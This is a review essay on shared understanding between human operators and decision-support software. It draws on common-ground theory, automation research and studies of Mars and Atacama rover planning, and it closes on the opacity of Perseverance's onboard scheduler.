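# Shared understanding between operators and decision-support software: the evidence on workload, confusion and transparency

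## Decision aids, workload and common ground: the basic ideas

A decision aid, also called decision-support software, is a program that gives an operator information, a recommendation or a ready-made decision. The operator is the person responsible for the outcome, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a ship's navigator or a mission planner. The aid can work through far more options than a person has time for, and it can save the operator a lot of mental effort. But the operator may then have a sound decision without knowing how the software reached it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried about this since computers took over much of the flying in airliners in the 1980s. One remedy they propose is to maintain common ground, a shared understanding between operator and software of what they are doing and why.

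### A case from Mars operations

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and staff on Earth had to write each rover a new plan every Martian day. They had 19.5 hours to get from studying the previous day's data to sending the new commands. Scientists asked for more observations than a rover could make, so that no capacity would be wasted. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner then used a program named MAPGEN to fit the requests together without breaking safety rules or draining the battery. One of MAPGEN's developers, Ari Jónsson, called it a "decision-support tool" in SpaceNews, which reported that it handled details that would take many people many hours.

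MAPGEN had a command, "plan all", that built the entire day's plan automatically. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that its plans were close to optimal in the number of observations they included, but the planners rarely used it. Every plan had to be approved at a meeting, where the planner presented it to scientists and mission specialists, answered their criticisms and signed off on it. Plans from "plan all" tended to have no intuitive structure, and the planners could not explain them. So they selected a few requests at a time and had the program fit those into the existing plan. Repeating this produced much the same result as "plan all", but the planners understood the plan because they had seen it built step by step.

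When constraints conflicted, the program could offer a limited explanation by displaying a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. During planning, nogoods could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers looked at them, to debug the system. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations, especially of why the planner could not do something, the clearest lesson of the project.

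This is the builders' own account, and they give no measurements of workload or understanding. The planners also complained that the plans from "plan all" left out scientific preferences that nobody had managed to encode. Some of their reluctance was therefore a judgement about the plans' quality, but the account does not show how much.

Automated planning on Mars has since gone much further. Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that planning software aboard the Perseverance rover took control in October 2023 and had operated for more than 400 plans by December 2025.

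### Four functions that software can take over

"Plan all" is one point on a wide range of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide what software can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. In air traffic control, for instance, a system might collect aircraft positions, work out that two aircraft will pass too close, choose a turn for one of them, and transmit the instruction. Designers can automate each function a little or a lot, independently of the others. The degree of automation is how much of this work the software does overall.

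The MAPGEN commands show that the software's share of a single function can vary in small steps. With "plan all", the program selected everything. With "plan selected goals", the planner chose which requests to add and the program decided where to put them. With "place selected goals", the planner also proposed an approximate time, and the program looked for the nearest valid slot. The software analysed the constraints in the same way under all three commands, and people kept the final say over what went to the rover. The commands differed only in how much of the selecting the planner did, which also affected how well the planner understood the result.

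### Common ground and how people build it

The idea of common ground comes from the study of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both partners have and that each takes the other to have. Two pianists playing a duet need common ground to settle on the same piece, and must keep updating it to stay in time. Clark and Brennan call this updating "grounding".

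In their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, A says something to B, assuming that if B gives evidence of a certain strength, A can believe B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that once A registers it, A will also believe B has understood. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. Unsure of the last words, she repeats them as a question, he confirms them, and she answers no. Although he uttered the question at the start, he did not succeed in asking it until she answered.

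To complete the acceptance phase, people look for positive evidence of understanding, and silence is not enough. Clark and Brennan describe the most common forms of this evidence. One is an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh". Another is a relevant next turn, since a fitting answer shows that the question was understood. The most basic is continued attention. If a listener looks puzzled or turns away, the speaker can tell that something has gone wrong.

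How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing, because they try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People need little evidence when they gossip. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan cite, however, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because a nearly correct number is useless. The rover planners also had a demanding purpose. They could learn what the rover would do the next day by reading the plan, but they also had to defend the plan to the people whose observations it left out, so they needed to know the reasons behind it.

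Checking also takes effort, and people try to keep the combined effort of both partners low. The effort depends on the medium. Saying "okay" takes almost none face to face, where the listener can time it exactly, but it takes more between two people typing, where it may interrupt. Speakers split long or difficult material into instalments and wait for the listener to confirm each one. The rover planners' habit of adding a few requests at a time looks very much like this. By contrast, a nogood of several hundred constraints was an explanation that took more effort to absorb than a planner under time pressure could spare.

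### The half that software leaves out

*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) applies the scheme to computers, using the example of a user named Don who wants to put two files into a public directory for his supervisor. He types a command to copy his report to "public", and the system prints a prompt. He does the same with his budget and gets another prompt. Later he finds that neither file is where he meant to put it. He had never created a directory called "public", so the system had copied the report to a file of that name and then overwritten it with the budget.

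Don's commands were presentations, but the acceptance phase was missing. The prompt showed that the machine was ready for another command, but Don took it as evidence that the machine had interpreted the last one as he intended. A line reporting that the system had created a new file named "public" would have exposed the mistake before the second command destroyed the first file. Experienced users learn to list the directory after copying, in effect doing the acceptance phase themselves. Brennan calls this the grounding problem: the evidence is hard to get, and the user has to do the work of getting it.

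With a decision aid, the same gap also exists in the other direction. The software presents a recommendation, and the operator clicks to accept it. The click records that the operator agreed but not whether they understood the recommendation, and most software would proceed the same way in either case.

How far the analogy holds is debatable. Clark and Brennan describe conversation between people, and Brennan extends the account to machines by reasoning and example, with the command-line systems of the time in mind. Mutual belief is also hard to ascribe to a scheduling program, which has no beliefs about what its user knows. The account is still useful in practice, because one can check whether any program shows how it interpreted an instruction and lets the operator query its output. Some researchers go further and argue that software should be designed as a team player.

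### Three kinds of confusion

Confusion here means an operator's inability to say what the software is doing, why it decided as it did, or what it will do next. The division follows questions that Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews as automation entered the cockpit, heard from pilots. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, list four: what the automation is doing at the moment, its reason for doing so, how the pilot ended up in this situation, and what the automation will do next. They add that pilots still ask such questions. (How the aircraft got into its present state is part of why it is behaving as it is.)

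An operator can know some of these things and not others. The rover planners had the whole plan in front of them, so they knew what the software had decided and what the rover would do, but not why. A 737 MAX pilot could be unsure what the automation was doing and what it would do next. Several automated systems on that aircraft can move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that sets the pitch of the nose. If the autopilot is pushing the nose down, pulling back on the control column stops the movement. If a system called MCAS is doing it, pulling back does not, because the designers disabled that cut-out while MCAS is active. A pilot who doesn't know which system is moving the stabiliser therefore can't predict whether pulling back will help. Barshi and colleagues point out that such a system can be completely predictable to its designer and still look random to the pilot.

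A remedy for one kind of confusion may not help with another. For example, a clear label for the active system would help the pilot but would not have helped the rover planners.

### How researchers measure the effects

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Experimenters usually measure it by having people rate it on a scale, testing how well they perform a secondary task at the same time, or counting the actions the main task requires. These measures need not agree. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that automated cockpits required less physical, observable work but a great deal of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives, and that total workload could go up or down.

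Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator about the situation. The questions are often about the outside world, such as where the other aircraft are, so an operator can score well and still be unable to explain the software's advice.

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the software. Most studies measure it by questionnaire, but some infer it from behaviour, such as how often operators follow a recommendation or how many other sources they consult.

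Researchers can directly count misuse (accepting wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting right advice) if they know which answer was correct. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave participants 120 simulated missions in which a program recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles, and participants accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. They also had to judge whether the program's information was accurate. The information was sometimes inaccurate even when the recommendation was right. Accepting a correct recommendation counted as a hit only if the participant also judged the information correctly, which helps separate informed decisions from lucky ones.

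### The SAT model of transparency

Researchers disagree over the definition of transparency, but here it means design that shows the operator the software's planned action, the reasons for it and its expected result. Many experiments build on the SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model sorts the information a display can show into three levels.

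| Level | What the operator sees | Example: software assigning uninhabited vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | The proposed route as a dashed line on a map |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints the software considered | Icons sized by speed of arrival and faded where a vehicle lacks the right equipment |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty | The chance of success, with a range around it |

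An operator might well wonder why the software passed over the closest vehicle. The level 2 display fades that vehicle's icon to show that it lacks the equipment for the job.

The levels resemble a standard account of situation awareness by the psychologist Mica Endsley, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends them together and projects what will follow. Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects and note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They do not expect transparency always to increase trust, because an operator who sees more of an unreliable system should trust it less. They also warn that extra information takes effort to read, so workload should rise unless the display also spares the operator some calculation.

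In grounding terms, the three levels all belong to the presentation phase. The software presents its advice more fully, but the levels include no way to check that the operator has understood it or for the operator to ask a question in return. A transparent display is therefore a different remedy from an exchange that builds common ground, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

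### Three claims to test separately

The argument for common ground often combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that software reduces the operator's workload, that the operator then loses track of the work, and that shared understanding restores performance.

To test whether a decision aid reduces workload, researchers need to compare the same work with and without the aid, or with more and less automation. They also need to specify which kind of workload they mean, because the number of keystrokes can drop while monitoring gets harder.

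To show that a decision aid increases confusion, a study has to find that operators understand less with the aid than without it, or less as the degree of automation goes up. Finding operators who cannot explain their software is not enough, because people often cannot explain a colleague's plan either.

**The claim that restoring shared understanding restores performance** requires evidence that performance had suffered in the first place, that the remedy improved understanding, and that performance improved as a result. A richer display might help simply because it contains more facts about the task. The test must also include cases where the software is wrong, since an operator who accepts everything will seem to perform very well as long as the advice is good. The evidence from the rover planners is inconclusive, because building plans in small steps helped them understand the plans but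 produced plans similar to those from "plan all".

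## Theory: why handing over decisions can leave operators confused

People who make a decision themselves usually know which options they rejected and why, and have a current picture of the work because they needed one to decide. When software makes the decision, the operator gets only the answer unless something else supplies this knowledge. Operators often still need it to fit other work around the decision, step in if it goes wrong, or justify it to other people, as the rover planners did at their approval meetings.

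The main writers on the subject agree on this much. They disagree about what could replace the missing knowledge.

### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the argument its classic form, writing mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge argues that experienced operators keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions about the process, rather than raw readings, and that these help them with the next ones. This mental picture takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system and suddenly has to take control must act on very little information.

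Longer-term knowledge also fades. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works, and that they recall this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge doubts that monitoring keeps the operator up to date. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

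Bainbridge's other objection applies directly to decision aids. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should decide which decisions to accept if designers brought in the computer because that judgement was not good enough.

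Bainbridge concludes that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work at a speed and with methods and criteria they can follow, even where another method would be technically better. The rover planners' small steps served the same purpose. Following the computer's decisions also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

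Bainbridge's five-page paper draws mostly on other people's studies of manual control, attention and training. It gives good reasons to expect operators' understanding to fade, but it does not compare their understanding with and without an aid.

### Feedback as a substitute

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that operators lose touch with automated systems because feedback is missing, not because of the "overautomation" that critics blamed. One of his cases is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

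Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The captain would still have delegated the flying, but a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier. On this view, people can delegate a task and stay informed, as long as whoever takes it over keeps reporting.

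Norman uses the 1979 crash of a commuter flight on Cape Cod to show that silence can do harm without any automation. The first officer said that the approach was too low, and the captain did not reply. The captain rarely replied to such calls, so the first officer did not notice that the captain was incapacitated. The case supports Norman's point about feedback but weakens his thought experiment, since a human partner can evidently be as uninformative as an autopilot.

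Feedback in Norman's sense requires more than making information available. On another flight, a fuel leak left the aircraft out of balance, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to compensate. All three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but nobody noticed until the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay, the crew member playing the engineer also missed the wheel position, although he had read the incident report.

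Norman admits that nobody yet knew how to provide feedback as naturally as a good crew does. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report this imbalance, but the next fault would involve some other system. Alarms with fixed thresholds were already so numerous and unreliable that they caused problems.

He and Bainbridge suggest different remedies. If operators lose track because they aren't shown what is going on, a better display or a running commentary should help a great deal. If they can learn what is going on only by working on the problem, a display can restore only part of that knowledge. Bainbridge suspected that a very good display might backfire, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, to the human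 factors field's own reliance on training, procedures and design.

### Joint activity and the basic compact

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, place the problem within a general theory of how people work together. They start from Herbert Clark's studies of conversation and add examples from relay races, road traffic and football coaching. Work counts as joint activity if the participants intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do, so two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not engaged in joint activity.

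Joint activity has three requirements in this account. The first is interpredictability, which means participants can predict each other's actions well enough to plan their own. The second is common ground, which Klein and colleagues treat as a continuing process of testing and repairing mutual understanding. The third is directability, which means participants can change what a partner is doing as conditions change. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers should build in directability from the beginning, along with observability, which lets users see what the software is doing and will do next.

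These requirements rest on what Klein and colleagues call the basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to put effort into coordinating, to repair misunderstandings, and to tell the others before dropping out. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly and avoid complicated short cuts. If they have never directly agreed to this and Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and leave him.

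Klein and colleagues think some loss of common ground is inevitable, and they describe one common way it goes unnoticed. One person assumes that a partner knows something. The partner does not know it and does not realize they need to, so they never ask. The first person takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

The same pattern appears in a simulator study of cockpit automation by Sarter and Woods. Pilots entered altitude limits for the approach to a runway, then entered a change when air traffic control switched the flight to the parallel runway. The system accepted the change but also deleted the altitude limits, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. A human colleague would have understood that the limits still applied. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood the deletion, and 12 of the 14 who did notice could not recover before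 the aircraft broke the limits. The pilots had set the limits themselves, so their confusion came more from an unannounced change, as Norman's account would predict, than from a lack of involvement in the decision.

Showing everyone the same information does not guarantee common ground either. During an army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared map. The brigade commander still radioed a member of his staff to point it out, because he could not tell whether the man had seen it.

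### Ten requirements for a "team player"

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) turn this theory into a list of requirements for software.

| Challenge | What the software would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic compact | Accept the shared goals and its own role, and signal when it cannot continue |
| 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty |
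| 3. Predictability | Behave predictably, and predict what its partners will do |
| 4. Directability | Let people limit and redirect its actions |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, goals, capacities and next actions obvious |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Recognise signs of its partners' state, such as pauses or a rapid pace |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Convey its goals and revise them when the situation changes |
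| 8. Collaboration | Treat plans as provisional and open to change by either side |
| 9. Attention management | Point people to what matters without flooding them with messages |
| 10. Cost control | Keep the effort of coordinating low |

A display based on the SAT model, which shows the software's plan, reasons and expected results, mostly addresses the fifth challenge. The second and sixth need information to flow from the operator to the software. Some of the demands also conflict. Software that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, and frequent reports on its status use up the operator's attention.

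### Coactive design and the burden-opacity prediction

Several of the same researchers went on to develop coactive design, an approach that starts from how people and machines will depend on each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) argue that engineers have concentrated on making machines able to do a task unaided and on deciding how much freedom to give them. The researchers want designers to work out first how the participants' tasks affect one another, and to let that shape what the machine does alone. For example, if an operator may need to help a robot navigate, the robot's navigation program must be able to accept guidance.

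In a later paper also titled *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) use the example of a guide dog to show how help creates new needs. A blind person who relies on a dog to get around safely must now tell the dog where to go. Similarly, giving a decision to software removes one task but creates others, such as finding out what the software chose and correcting it.

A designer who only chooses a level of automation can easily miss what the operator and the software need from each other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) instead lists these needs for each step of a task. The operator may want to see how the software ranked the options when it selects an action, and its reasoning and level of confidence before approving that action. Some needs are "hard", meaning the work cannot proceed unless they are met. Others are "soft", like a colleague's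 warning that they are running late, and designers can leave them out without the system visibly failing.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, expected software to become less of a burden to manage as it decides more, but also more opaque if designers provide no support for interdependence. By opacity they mean that team members cannot stay aware enough of one another's state and actions to perform well together. At some point the harm from opacity should outweigh the effort saved, so the team should perform best before the software reaches full autonomy. They tested this prediction in a simulated block-moving game.

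Falling workload and rising opacity do not guarantee that performance peaks before full autonomy. Suppose that handing over one more decision improves performance by *b*, through saved effort, and worsens it by *c*, through poorer coordination. Performance rises while *b* is larger than *c* and falls once *c* is larger, so it peaks before full autonomy only if *c* overtakes *b* along the way. This is plausible if designers automate the most tedious steps first and leave until last the choices that most affect the operator's own work. If *b* stays larger throughout, full autonomy gives the best performance even though the operator is then most confused.

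### When the prediction should fail

The prediction should fail when the software's work and the operator's work are independent. If neither has to adjust to the other, the operator can coordinate just as well without knowing what the software is doing. *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams* proposes that task interdependence changes how a robot's autonomy affects situation awareness.

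It should also fail when the operator never needs to intervene or answer for the result. Norman says that if equipment never failed and could handle every situation, neither the operator nor the feedback would be needed. Bainbridge identifies more practical cases. Where shutting a plant down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically. Where a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the response has to be automatic because even a well-informed operator could not act in time. She adds that if that response cannot be made reliable, and failure would be too damaging, the plant should not be built.

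Automation need not become more opaque to operators if its design gives them the knowledge they lack and a means of control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers can combine high levels of automation with high levels of human control, though some situations require full human control or full computer control.

Norman's account also suggests a different curve. He thought the automation of his day caused trouble because it was at an intermediate level, able to do the routine work but not to handle every abnormality. In a later essay on self-driving cars, he recalls arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. That implies that performance dips shortly before full automation and recovers once the machine can cope with everything. Johnson and colleagues predict a decline at the highest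 levels of automation because their operator still has work to do alongside the software. The two views are compatible, but they concern different jobs.

### Objections to the theory

Some researchers doubt that common ground explains even how people work with each other. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, had difficulty applying Clark's model to a recording of abdominal surgery performed with an endoscopic camera, and concluded that common ground was "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism". Koschmann (2016), in *The Trouble with Common Ground*, adds that the model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for participants from one step of an interaction to the next.

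Klein and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They warn that any single analogy can mislead, and that conversation is a poor model for following a plan or taking orders. They also describe common ground as something people keep repairing and never fully achieve. These points still don't explain how meaning emerges, but some of the argument doesn't need that explanation. For example, researchers don't need a theory of mutual belief to ask operators what their software will do next. The proposed remedy depends more on Clark's model. If that model is a poor fit for talk in an operating room, there is less reason to assume that similar exchanges with a machine will restore understanding.

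Another objection, from the computer scientist William Clancey, is that software cannot be a partner at all. Clancey, whom Klein and colleagues discuss, prefers to call such programs assistants and argues that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets the participants have projects of their own. Klein and colleagues are sympathetic and concede that no automation existing or in prospect in 2004 could fully enter a basic compact. They thought a future program might at best take part as a young child does, interpreting things literally and missing nuances. They keep the language of teamwork because it may help designers avoid surprises.

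That is a reasonable defence of a design metaphor, but the objection reveals a drawback. If the software cannot detect and correct a misunderstanding, the operator has to do it, so the software saves less effort than it was supposed to.

One can also object that people do not need to understand a reliable tool. Few passengers know how a lift decides which floor to serve next, and they are no worse off. Klein and colleagues themselves observe that people readily entrust tasks to simple, predictable mechanisms. The usual reply is that a tool that is reliable on average can still fail in a particular case, so its users need some way to recognise failures. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that without reliable indicators of failure, people who use AI in fields such as medicine and finance can lose autonomy within their own area of expertise. Bainbridge argues that the most successful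 automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

These replies justify accepting less than full understanding. An operator who only has to decide when to stop relying on a tool may manage with a good warning of failure and no explanation of the tool's reasoning. The rover planners needed that explanation because they had to defend their plans.

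## Field observation: scientists working with a rover in the Atacama Desert

The theory predicts that people who hand decisions to software will often not know the reasons for those decisions. One way to check this is to watch people use such software for their own work. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports observations from two field seasons in which scientists in Pittsburgh used a rover named Zoë to search for life in Chile's Atacama Desert. It concluded that the obstacles to common ground change as a rover becomes more autonomous. Stubbs's doctoral thesis, *Robot-Proxy Grounding* (2008), gives a longer account of the study, with extracts from the field notes.

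### Two teams and a rover

NASA paid for most of the project, which was partly a rehearsal for Mars missions. Zoë was a four-wheeled, solar-powered rover with cameras, a spectrometer and a fluorescence imager (a camera under its body that pointed at the ground). The imager sprayed the soil with water or dyes, lit it with a flash, and recorded whether anything glowed the way chlorophyll, DNA or other biological molecules would.

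Biologists, geologists and instrument specialists in Pittsburgh wrote plans for the rover, Zoë. Because Zoë was still under development, they sent the plans to an engineering team in the desert, who interpreted them, commanded the rover, packaged the data by hand and sent it back. So some of what looked to the scientists like the rover's behaviour was the engineers' work. The engineers, in turn, did not always know the reasons for a plan, and one remarked while carrying one out, "For some reason, they want another [panorama]".

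One observer sat with the scientists, and one or two stayed with the engineers. The observers limited contact between the sites so that each could see events as the local group saw them. In total, they watched for 379 hours in 2004 and 493 hours in 2005, and collected emails, presentations and the plans.

The researchers then searched this material for errors and miscommunications, such as a mistake in a plan or a misreading of one. They classed a problem as one of common ground if the scientists and the rover lacked mutual knowledge, and they recorded what kind of knowledge was missing. Sometimes it was context (what the rover had done and the conditions it was working in), and sometimes it was transparency (insight into the logic of the rover's decisions). Stubbs reports 57 common-ground problems in two weeks of 2004 and 91 in 23 days of 2005.

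The full tally for 2005 contains 213 instances of error or miscommunication, of which 120 involved a lack of common ground. (That is more than 91, presumably because recurring problems were counted more than once.) The scientists lacked information in 63 of the 120 instances, the robot or the engineers in 45, and both sides in 12. The 45 include 18 misinterpretations of plans and 17 cases where someone didn't know about a protocol, so many of them were probably misunderstandings between people. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2006), in *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had likewise attributed the first season's problems to distance and to the disciplines' different outlooks. Most of the 93 instances unrelated to common ground were bad or missing data.

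### Grading the rover's autonomy

To compare conditions, the researchers regrouped the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish into sensing, planning and acting. They graded each by how much outside guidance the rover needed. At low autonomy, people had to supply both information and procedures. At moderate autonomy, people supplied some information, such as intermediate steps or settings, and the rover carried out the procedures alone. At high autonomy, the rover could determine the information it needed and continue unaided for long periods.

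| Operating condition | What the rover did by itself | Autonomy | What mainly puzzled the scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular operations, 2004 | Recorded its own state and detected obstacles and some failures; engineers often drove it | Mostly low | What had happened, and in what conditions |
| Regular operations, 2005 | Drove between places the scientists chose, steering around obstacles | Low to moderate | Exactly what it had done, and where |
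| Science autonomy, during parts of 2005 | Collected and interpreted data on the way, and decided whether to measure further | High for all three | Why it had made its decisions |

An incident from 2004 shows what the researchers mean by missing context. The scientists received a fluorescence image in which nearly half the field of view glowed. They spent most of a day considering whether it was life, a broken camera or something else before concluding that sunlight had got in, which someone standing next to the rover could have told them much sooner.

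With the science autonomy software running, the main cause of autonomy-related problems shifted almost entirely from missing context to a lack of transparency. Stubbs reports that the transparency problems generally took more days to resolve. Being in the desert would not have been enough to solve them, because a person watching Zoë drive past a patch of lichen still could not have seen why the software did not stop the rover. Two episodes from 2005 show the difference.

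### Context images of the wrong ground

The fluorescence imager photographed a patch of soil only about 10 centimetres across. To see where that patch lay, the scientists asked the rover to take a wider photograph of the same spot, called a context image, with another camera. On day 3 of the season, one of these context images missed the spot.

After the trouble in 2004, the engineers had begun sending the scientists a daily "robot report" that listed which actions the rover had carried out, which had succeeded or failed, and which instruments had broken down. The report supplied information that the rover could not yet send on its own. A scientist learned from it that the rover had moved before taking the photograph, but not why it had moved.

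The next day the scientists worked out the reason. After each fluorescence image, the rover moved back half a metre and ploughed a mark in the soil. The command for the context image did not allow for this, so the camera was photographing the mark. They concluded that they should have commanded the rover to move 1 metre instead of 1.5. They used the new distance for several days, but the problem recurred on day 10. By day 11 they had gone back to 1.5 metres because they had found that they needed the mark and that the rover had to travel the full distance to return to its starting position.

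The report helped because it showed that the rover had moved, which the scientists had not known. Since the rover followed a fixed routine, they could then work out the cause. However, the scientists did all of the adjusting. The rover could not detect that its photographs were useless, so nothing corresponding to the acceptance phase of a conversation took place. Although this was a problem of context, it took more than a week to settle.

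### Follow-up images that never came

The second episode involved software that decided when to use the imager's dyes. In *Autonomous Rover Detection and Response Applied to the Search for Life*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues explain that they wanted to save the dye for promising samples because applying it was slow and the rover carried a limited supply.

On a standard drive of 180 metres, the rover stopped every 30 metres, sprayed water and took an image of chlorophyll fluorescence. The software divided the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels and averaged the brightness in each, so that a single noisy pixel would not trigger a detection. It converted each average into a probability that the cell contained chlorophyll, then combined these into a probability for the whole image. If that probability was 50% or more, the rover applied the dyes and took further images, which added about 15 minutes.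 The rover followed up only the first three positive samples on each drive, because the day's planners needed to know roughly how long the drive would take.

On day 1, a scientist looking at a fluorescence image asked why the rover had not followed it up. An engineer working with the scientists agreed that it should have. Later that evening the engineer blamed rounding errors and the way the software managed resources, and added that the algorithm was designed for much longer drives. The same question came up on days 2, 3 and 4, and again on day 15, when a scientist suggested that the software was responding to the difference between two readings and the engineer replied that it used the raw signal. They never found out why the follow-ups were missing.

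The engineers in Chile knew that water on the rocks or sunlight under the rover sometimes disrupted the follow-up mechanism. The scientists did not have this information, so they had to examine how strong the chlorophyll signal was in each image and calculate the time of day to see whether the sun could have interfered.

The scientists already knew that the rover had taken no follow-up, but they could not learn why from the robot report, which listed actions without reasons. A weak signal, a used-up quota, stray sunlight or a rounding error could each have explained this. If the report had given the calculated probability and the remaining quota for each sample, the scientists could have ruled out some of these explanations. They would still have needed the engineers to identify a programming fault or describe conditions on the ground.

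The software sometimes malfunctioned and the scientists were right to be suspicious of it, so the episode is not a pure case of sound advice with no explanation. But the software was also useful. Smith and colleagues compared its choices with the scientists' own judgements of 24 samples and found that they agreed on 19. The scientists judged that 8 samples contained photosynthetic organisms. The software had followed up 7 of those, along with 4 that the scientists judged to contain none.

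That leaves only one missed follow-up in the evaluation, which seems hard to reconcile with the scientists' repeated complaints. One possible explanation is that the evaluation excluded samples taken after the quota was full. A scientist who was not thinking of the quota would have seen chlorophyll in those samples but no follow-up. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2007) later reported in *Life in the Atacama* that onboard analysis improved the quality of the returned data in all four uses they tested. The software could therefore confuse the scientists even though it generally improved their data.

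### What the counts can and cannot show

Common-ground problems occurred about four times a day in both seasons (57 in two weeks and 91 in 23 days). The study is therefore better evidence that the kind of confusion changed than that confusion increased.

The flat rate of problems does not rule out an increase in the time scientists spent confused. Researchers counted each problem once, whether it puzzled the team for two weeks or the team cleared it up in an afternoon, so total confusion may have grown if transparency problems lasted longer. The season totals also combine days with and without the science autonomy software, so they do not show how the rate of problems differed with the software on and off, which would be the most useful comparison.

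By 2005 the scientists also had more experience, the rover navigated better, and the robot report supplied context that had been missing the year before. The report alone could have reduced the share of context problems. A comparison within 2005 is fairer because the scientists received the report in both operating conditions that year. In regular operations they still struggled mainly to work out what the rover had done, while with science autonomy they struggled to work out why it had done it.

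This contrast is real but partly built into the comparison. During regular operations the scientists chose where to measure, so they had little reason to ask why the rover had picked a spot. Questions about why it had picked a spot became possible once the software made such choices. The less obvious results are that these questions came to dominate the autonomy-related problems and generally took longer to answer.

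The researchers studied one team and one robot, and they did not measure workload. The follow-up software presumably saved the scientists from specifying some measurements, but the detective work took up their time, and nobody compared the two. The researchers were also close to the project. Wettergreen helped to write both the field study and the engineers' evaluation of the software, and Stubbs used the observations to propose a remedy, a program that stands in for the rover during planning. This gave them unusual access, but a team looking for common-ground problems may also be more likely to classify a fault as one.

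### Operators of planning software on Mars

Most of the later evidence comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Mars rovers. This evidence supports the idea that operators need to know why the software produced a given result, but it also suggests that greater autonomy can make it harder to know what happened.

JPL calls the system built around Perseverance's onboard planner Simple Planner. The planner revises the rover's schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and again if an activity fails or doesn't run on schedule. Under the previous system, staff could tell from the plan they had sent what the rover was doing and when. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, warn that the schedule on board can now differ greatly from the one on Earth. JPL therefore wrote a program that uses data from the rover to produce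 a corrected copy of the plan. A display also shows how the schedule changed during the day, down to individual activities.

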